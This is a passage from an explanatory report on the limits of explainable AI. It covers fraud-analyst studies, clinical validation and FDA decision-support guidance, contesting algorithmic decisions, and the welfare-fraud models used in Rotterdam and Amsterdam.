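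Part of the difference comes from the fraud rate. If analysts had caught fraud and raised false alarms at the 2021 rates in a sample with 15% fraud, their accuracy would have been about 77% with data alone, 72% with the score, and 79% with the score and TreeSHAP. The finding that data alone was best therefore depended on the artificial sample. Accuracy is also a poor measure at the real 15% rate, because an analyst who approved everything would be right 85% of the time, more often than any group in the table.

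Most of the remaining difference comes from how well analysts did with the score alone. In 2021 they did about as well as chance, so explanations had more room to help than in 2022, when analysts already did well. Even so, the 2021 improvement from adding explanations was not statistically significant, and it came from only 200 transactions. Analysts used to 15% fraud may also have approved too many transactions in a sample with 50%. The 2022 study is the better guide, but it had only three analysts, and they saw the explanations last, after they had got used to working without them.

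In both studies of confidence in fraud and risk review, explanations made people more confident but did not improve their decisions. Analysts in the 2022 study felt sure of 24% of their decisions with the score alone and 36% with LIME, but they passed on about as many cases. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues found no gain in accuracy among 37 participants, some of them professional fraud analysts. Their models were logistic regression and LightGBM, so none of this evidence from fraud review involves deep networks. Common automated tests of explanations also did not predict which ones people would find clear or useful.

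### Should medicine rely on validation instead?

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care*, argue that current explanation methods can't tell a doctor whether to trust a prediction about one patient. As Rudin had argued, a post-hoc explanation may be wrong for that patient. Even a correct explanation shows only which inputs mattered, so the doctor still has to judge whether they mattered for a good reason. People tend to assume a sensible reason themselves, so the explanation reassures them without justification.

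They recommend thorough validation instead, including on patients from other hospitals, although they still think explanations can help developers and auditors find faults in a model. Medicine already accepts treatments on the basis of testing. For example, doctors prescribe paracetamol because trials show that it is safe and effective, even though researchers only partly understand how it works.

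The experiments above mostly support their doubts about individual patients. Researchers also rarely check whether explanations help. *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction*, a review of models for sepsis in intensive care, found 64 studies that reported explanations, but few that showed how the explanations would change what clinicians do.

Validation also has limits, because a model that performs well on average can still fail for some patients. Sivaraman and colleagues tested their system on the records of 6,928 patients. Its recommendations were better than the original doctors' choices overall, but not for patients with many abnormal signs. An institution can validate the model separately for such groups, but only if it knows which groups to check.

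Explanations sometimes expose a shortcut that validation would miss. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes the best-known case, in which models trained on a table of pneumonia patients learned that asthma lowers the risk of death. Patients with asthma were less likely to die because hospitals treated them more intensively. A neural network was the most accurate model, but the researchers decided not to use it on patients. A simpler rule-based model had revealed the asthma pattern, and they feared that the network had learned others like it.

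Testing the network on more patients from the same hospitals would not have exposed the problem, since asthma was in fact associated with lower mortality there. The danger was that a hospital would use the prediction to send these patients home, depriving them of the treatment that kept them alive. An interpretable model revealed the problem, which supports Rudin's argument more than it supports post-hoc methods. Still, anyone who suspected the pattern could have checked the network for it by adding or removing asthma in a few rows.

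The insulin study shows how a team can waste such a warning. Its early explanations gave a lot of weight to missing records, and sometimes claimed that rising blood sugar called for less insulin. He and colleagues treated these as faults in the explanation. They added penalties to the regression that calculates the attributions, so that it now minimises

error in reproducing the network's outputs + Σ λₖ × (violation of medical rule k),

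where λₖ sets how strictly the explanation must obey rule k. One of the rules discourages emphasis on missing records. The explanations' overlap with the features that experts considered most important rose from 58.6% to 80.6%, but the network itself did not change. If it really did rely on missing records, the new explanations hide that from the doctor. They are more plausible but possibly less faithful.

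### A missing lactate test

A hypothetical example shows why a doctor might need that information. A deep tabular model estimates the risk of sepsis for patients on a ward and raises an alert when the risk reaches 20%. Its inputs include blood lactate, which often rises in sepsis. Doctors usually order the test only when they are worried, so most patients in the training data who had no result were fairly well, and the network has learned to associate a missing result with lower risk.

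A new patient has a fast heart rate, but nobody has taken blood yet. The model predicts a 9% risk, compared with an average of 15%. The Shapley values are −15 percentage points for the missing lactate test, +6 for heart rate and +3 for age. The software then runs the model again with several possible lactate results in place of the missing value.

| Lactate (mmol/L) | Predicted risk |
|---|---|
| Missing | 9% |
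| 1.0 | 12% |
| 2.0 | 21% |
| 4.0 | 46% |

The doctor can rightly conclude that the low score depends on the missing test, and that a result of 2.0 or more would trigger an alert. The model even assigns a lower risk when the result is missing than when it is normal. The doctor also knows that the result is missing because the patient has only just arrived, which is information the model lacks. The score is therefore weak evidence that this patient is well and no reason to skip the test.

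The doctor can't conclude from these numbers that the patient's lactate is normal or that the true risk is 46%. They also can't conclude that lowering lactate would make the patient safer, because the model uses it as a sign of illness, and lactate may not be a cause.

The attribution alone would have been easy to misread, since "missing lactate: −15" could seem reassuring. The table of alternatives makes the problem much clearer. Cardiovascular staff interviewed for *Prescribing a dose of transparency* suggested a similar arrangement, in which the screen shows SHAP values by default and users can click to see counterfactuals for predictions that look doubtful.

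### What the FDA expects a clinician to be able to review

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which can include software that advises clinicians. Its non-binding guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software*, issued on January 29, 2026, explains when such software does not count as a device. Among other conditions, the software must let health professionals independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they rely mainly on their own judgment.

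To meet this condition, the FDA recommends that the software or its labelling provide:

- the intended users and patients, and the inputs the software needs
- a plain-language account of the method and of the data behind it
- the results of clinical validation, including groups for whom performance is untested or varies widely
- relevant facts about the individual patient, including missing, corrupted or unexpected inputs

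The guidance applies to software of any complexity and doesn't require SHAP or any other explanation method. But one of its examples comes close to requiring a local explanation. In that example, software that suggests follow-up options after a mammogram fails the condition for three reasons: clinicians can't see which key variables influenced the recommendation, the software doesn't adequately disclose its inputs, and it doesn't give enough detail about its development and validation data. A list of Shapley values would fix only the first of these faults.

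The sepsis model would count as a device even with a perfect explanation, because the FDA considers clinicians unlikely to have time to review the basis of an urgent recommendation. The agency also warns that people over-rely on automated suggestions more when they have to act quickly, and it lists software that raises an alarm for sepsis as an example of a device. Flagging the missing lactate result would still be good practice, but it wouldn't exempt the model from regulation.

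## Public services: using an explanation to contest a decision

Suppose a city uses a model to choose which welfare recipients to investigate for fraud, and flags anyone who scores above 0.60. One woman scores 0.66. She hasn't broken any rules, but her file still lists three adult housemates who moved out last year. An investigator asks for her bank statements and then visits her home.

A counterfactual explanation might show her that the city wouldn't have flagged her if she were ten years older or lived alone. This is recourse, which accepts the decision and shows what to change, and it is useless to her because she can't change her age and already lives alone. She needs contestation, which means showing that the decision was wrong. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, describe recourse as an attempt to change a future decision and contestation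 as an attempt to change a past one. Contestation also puts her in conflict with the agency, which may prefer that nobody finds the error.

Contesting a decision often matters more in public services than in lending, because a refused borrower can try another lender but a welfare recipient has to deal with the city. The city also has a good reason not to offer recourse, since advice on how to avoid being flagged would help people who are cheating.

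### What makes a decision wrong

Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, start by defining a correct decision. Let y be 1 if the woman has broken the rules and 0 if she hasn't. Three decisions can then come apart:

- The normatively correct decision is to flag her only if y = 1.
- The epistemically correct decision is to flag her only if p(x) > τ. Here p(x) is the true probability that someone with her features x has broken the rules, and τ is the threshold the city has chosen.
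- The actual decision is to flag her if p̂(x̃) > τ, where p̂ is the model's estimate and x̃ is her record, mistakes included.

If 65% of people with her true features had broken the rules, flagging her at a threshold of 0.60 would be epistemically correct, even though she is innocent. If only 20% had, the flag would be both epistemically and factually wrong.

These definitions hold the city to its own standards. They don't help someone who thinks that the threshold is too low or that the city shouldn't profile people at all. Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately leave such ethical objections aside. The narrow focus is useful in practice because most disputes never reach a court, and an official is more likely to accept an argument based on the agency's own rules.

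### When an explanation clashes with common sense

Many researchers have hoped that explanations would give people grounds to contest a decision. According to Freiesleben and colleagues, Selbst and Barocas gave the most detailed version of this view in 2018. They argued that people need to combine an explanation with their own intuition. If the explanation shows that the model treats a feature in a way that makes no sense, they have a reason to object.

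Freiesleben and colleagues give an example from German credit data. A model rejected an applicant who asked for 1,344 marks but would have approved the same person for 1,382. LIME also gave the requested amount a positive weight, meaning that it counted a larger request in the applicant's favour. These odd results are not surprising, because the model was a single decision tree that was right in 68% of test cases, whereas approving everyone would have been right in about 70%.

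They then ask what such a clash proves if the intuition is sound.

| Intuition | Explanation that can clash with it | What the clash proves |
|---|---|---|
| Very similar people should get the same decision | Counterfactual | A wrong decision for this person or someone similar |
| More of a favourable feature shouldn't lower the score | LIME, if it fits closely enough | A wrong estimate for this person or someone similar |
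| Certain facts are enough to justify a decision | Anchor, if it overlaps enough with those facts | A wrong decision for this person or someone similar |

In each case, the error may be in the decision about the similar person. A slightly adjusted version of one of their counterexamples shows how. Applicants have a single feature x between 0 and 1, and the true probability that they will repay is also x. The lender approves anyone whose estimated probability is above 0.50. The model wrongly estimates this probability as 2x when x is below 0.5, and as 2 − 2x otherwise.

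| x | True probability | Model's estimate | Correct decision | Actual decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.40 | Refuse | Refuse |
| 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.52 | Refuse | Approve |

The applicant at 0.20 can correctly point out that an almost identical applicant at 0.26 would get the loan. But that approval is the mistake, so treating the two consistently would mean refusing both.

A conflict with LIME's explanation can be even weaker evidence that a decision was wrong. At x = 0.60, the model's estimate is 0.80 and falls as x rises, although the true probability rises. LIME would correctly report that the estimate has a slope of −2. Yet the model correctly approves everyone within 0.1 of this applicant, even though its estimates are wrong.

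The proofs are convincing, but they concern what would justify reversing a decision. Huang and Grote distinguish this from a lower standard, under which evidence of a serious possibility of error is enough to trigger a review. The applicant who was 38 marks short of approval would seem to meet that standard. Freiesleben and colleagues would answer that most models make errors somewhere, so reviewing every clash might mean reviewing a great many decisions.

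### Evidence that can overturn a decision

Freiesleben and colleagues identify three stronger kinds of evidence: conflicting predictions from equally good models, wrong entries in the record, and relevant facts missing from the model's inputs.

Developers make many choices that the data don't settle, such as the random numbers a network starts from. Different choices can produce models that are about equally accurate but disagree about particular people, which researchers call predictive multiplicity. Suppose the city trains 20 such models, and 14 flag the woman while 6 don't. Whichever decision is correct, at least 6 of the 20 models get it wrong. In general,

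P(a randomly drawn model is wrong about her) ≥ min(share that flag her, share that don't),

which is 30% here. This assumes that her record is accurate.

This 30% bound applies to a model drawn at random, before anyone knows what that model decides, so it is not the chance that her flag is wrong. It can also be a poor guide to how strong a case is, so the vote count is more useful to her. If 19 of the 20 models clear her and the city happens to use the one that flags her, the bound drops to 5%, although she now has a much better argument. And if all 20 models learned from the same biased investigations, they may all agree and all be wrong.

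A wrong entry is easier to use in a challenge. If the woman proves that her housemates have left, and the model gives the corrected record a score of 0.55, then the city shouldn't have flagged her by its own method. To make this argument, she needs to see her record and query the model with different values, which Freiesleben and colleagues call what-if access. The argument assumes that the model is right about the corrected record, but a city that relies on the model can hardly object to that.

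Correcting a wrong entry does not always change the decision. In the loan example, the lender would refuse even if the late payments turned out to belong to someone else with the same name.

Finally, a model can't consider facts for which it has no column. A student accused of cheating can show a professor dated drafts of an essay, and the woman could show bank statements that rule out undeclared income. Freiesleben and colleagues offer a proof that, with ideal predictions, taking more evidence into account never increases the expected number of wrong decisions. That is true for a threshold of 0.50. With a different threshold, the expected number can rise, though the expected total harm won't if the threshold reflects how serious each kind of error is. In practice, the harder problem is that nobody can query the model about a column it doesn't have, so the woman has to persuade an official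 that her evidence matters.

### When a counterfactual is enough

For discrimination, one of the ethical grounds that Freiesleben and colleagues set aside, a counterfactual can be strong evidence about the decision itself. If an employer's model would have offered a rejected applicant an interview had only the applicant's race been different, Huang and Grote consider that enough to demand a review. This holds even if one more year of experience would also have led to an interview.

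Counterfactual search methods usually miss the cases that matter most for a discrimination claim, because they often hold race, sex and age fixed. Changing one of these features at a time can also miss discrimination. A model might reject a Black woman, and still reject her if only her race or only her sex were different, but accept a white man with the same record. Three protected features give seven combinations of changes to check, even if each feature has only one alternative value.

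A counterfactual is often only part of the case for contesting a decision. Kyle Behm, who has bipolar disorder, was turned down for low-skilled service jobs after taking personality tests. To contest the rejections, Behm would need to show that a better test result would have led to an interview, that his disorder had affected the result, and that the disorder was irrelevant to the work.

Huang and Grote also describe an invented patient, Yaojun, whom a hospital's model rates as at high risk of chronic fatigue because of a vegan diet. Vegan diets often contain little iron, so the pattern is reasonable in general. But Yaojun has thalassemia, a blood disorder that tends to cause excess iron, so the model is probably wrong. The counterfactual "if you were not vegan" is useful only to someone who knows these medical facts.

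They therefore propose letting people query the model with several questions of their own, helped by a caseworker who knows the law and the subject. This would require a limit on the number of questions, to protect the model and other people's data. For errors in the record, they recommend simply showing people their data and asking whether it is correct.

### Finding the entry worth checking

An attribution can help someone decide where to look for a mistake, though it can't show that a decision was wrong. If the woman learns that the three housemates raised her score the most, she will spot the mistake at once and can ask for a new score with the entry corrected.

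Attributions are less useful for finding errors that omit favourable information. Suppose the woman has just started a part-time job that would lower her score, but her record still shows no job. If the reference person has no job either, the Shapley value for employment is zero, so the attributions give her no reason to check that entry. An agency should therefore provide the whole record along with the attributions.

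### Rotterdam's welfare-fraud model

From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam used a model to rank its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients by their risk of fraud. *Suspicion Machines Methodology*, by Braun, Constantaras and colleagues, describes the model as a gradient-boosted ensemble of 500 decision trees. Its 315 inputs included age, gender, language skills and caseworkers' comments on people's appearance. The city referred people in the top 10% for investigation and investigated about 1,000 a year on average. Some only had to provide documents, but investigators visited others at home and reportedly counted toothbrushes. Small errors could lead to lower benefits or large repayments.

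The people involved received no useful reasons. Government-backed auditors found that people couldn't tell whether the algorithm had flagged them, according to a report carried by the Rainforest Journalism Fund. Without knowing that, a person can't contest the model's part in the decision.

Journalists at Lighthouse Reports (2023) and their partners took two years to obtain the model. They sent more than 100 freedom-of-information requests across a dozen countries, and only Rotterdam gave them the model file. The city refused to release the training data but sent a web page with charts of each column, and the page's code accidentally contained the real rows, without names.

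Braun and colleagues then took a model-agnostic approach: they made two copies of the data, listed everyone as a man in one and as a woman in the other, and ran the model on both. People were 1.25 times as likely to be in the high-risk group when listed as women as when listed as men. They were 2.22 times as likely to be in it when listed as having poor Dutch as when listed as having good Dutch. When the researchers changed several columns at once, migrant mothers were more than five times as likely to be in the group as single Dutch men.

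In the original data, women scored about 0.01 higher than men on average. When the team changed only gender, the gap was almost 0.02, because other differences between men and women had partly hidden the effect.

The model's bias against women was visible only across thousands of cases, and an individual explanation could easily have failed to reveal it. Gender moved the average score by less than 0.02, so a woman far above the cut-off would typically still have been above it as a man. A counterfactual that changed her gender would then have shown no change in the decision.

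The tests were limited because some altered rows described unlikely people, such as someone over 60 with a young child, although tests on synthetic data gave mostly similar results. The journalists also didn't know who had broken the rules, so they could show that the model treated groups differently but not that it was wrong more often about one group.

An explanation of a single score would not have revealed the model's other faults, which lay in its training data and overall performance. The training data included only 52 people under 27, when a representative sample would have had about 880, yet the model gave young people higher scores. The city's evaluation found the model only 50% better at finding fraud than random selection.

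Rotterdam had already paused the model in 2021, after the outside audit and its own tests, which found bias that the city couldn't remove. Van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes argue in *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State* that the city could have identified the bias before using the model by examining its categories in light of Dutch welfare history.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam used its Smart Check model to screen new welfare applications and select which ones to send to investigators. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes the model as an explainable boosting machine (EBM), whose explanations of individual scores are exact. The model used 15 features and flagged applications that scored above 0.56. The city left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid features such as postcodes that could stand in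 for them.

According to the Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry, the model shows which data led to each label. One employee would check each flag, another would investigate, and a third would make the final decision. The city therefore didn't regard the process as the kind of automated decision-making that the GDPR's right to contest covers. The entry doesn't mention any way for applicants to see or challenge the label.

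An advisory council of welfare recipients and their advocates challenged the system as a whole. According to the city's research site, openresearch.amsterdam, the council objected in March 2022 that using age as a risk factor was discriminatory, and that processing so much personal data to find a few irregularities was disproportionate. The developers removed features that might discriminate but continued with the project. The council needed only a description of the model and its inputs to make these objections, not an explanation of anyone's score.

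The city then tested the first version on past applications, and investigators rechecked the ones it flagged. Lighthouse Reports gives the results by nationality:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share flagged among those with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
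| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model was harsher on non-Dutch applicants by the first three measures, but by the last, its flags were more often wrong for Dutch applicants. The city chose to equalise the share of all applicants wrongly flagged. It retrained the model with different weights on past cases involving Western and non-Western nationals, which removed most of the gap.

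The bias returned in the opposite direction when the city used the model on live applications in 2023. Women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch applicants. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that the pilot covered nearly 1,600 applications. The model flagged more people than before and was no better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved a closer look.

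The city gives a more favourable account on its research site, where it reports that the model seemed to perform better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. The journalists' account is easier to trust because they published the figures behind it, though they relied on the city to run the calculations. In both accounts, the city couldn't rule out discrimination. The alderman in charge stopped the project in November 2023, and Amsterdam went back to selection by caseworkers, which its own analysis had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals.

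The EBM's exact explanations could show how each of the 15 features affected an applicant's score, but not whether the applicant deserved to be investigated. The errors became known because investigators checked the applications and analysts counted the mistakes in each group. In Freiesleben and colleagues' terms, this meant comparing the model's decisions with investigators' best estimate of y, which no query to the model can provide.

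Neither city used a deep network, so these cases don't show how well model-agnostic explanations of deep networks work. But a deep network would not have made the decisions any easier to contest. Rotterdam could still have hidden its flags, and Amsterdam would have lost its exact explanations and still needed the checks.

### Problems outside the model

Buszydlik, Altmeyer and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Affordances and Constraints of Explainable AI in Safety-Critical Contexts*, studied an opaque model that a major Dutch city once used to detect welfare fraud. They identified five types of hazard that introducing the model could have created. They conclude that explanation methods can, in many cases, reasonably address only a small fraction of such hazards, and that several major ones would have remained even if the model had been interpretable. Amsterdam's experience is consistent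 with that conclusion.

A right to appeal may not reassure people much. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* reports on a study in which a hypothetical right of appeal only slightly raised benefit recipients' trust in AI and didn't change their basic opposition to it.

People also need to know that an agency is using a model. The digital rights group Bits of Freedom (2025) examined the ten largest Dutch municipalities and found that they provide too little information about their algorithms. When it requested their impact assessments, eight missed the legal deadline for deciding on the request. A welfare recipient who needs such documents to contest a flag could face the same delay while an investigation goes ahead.
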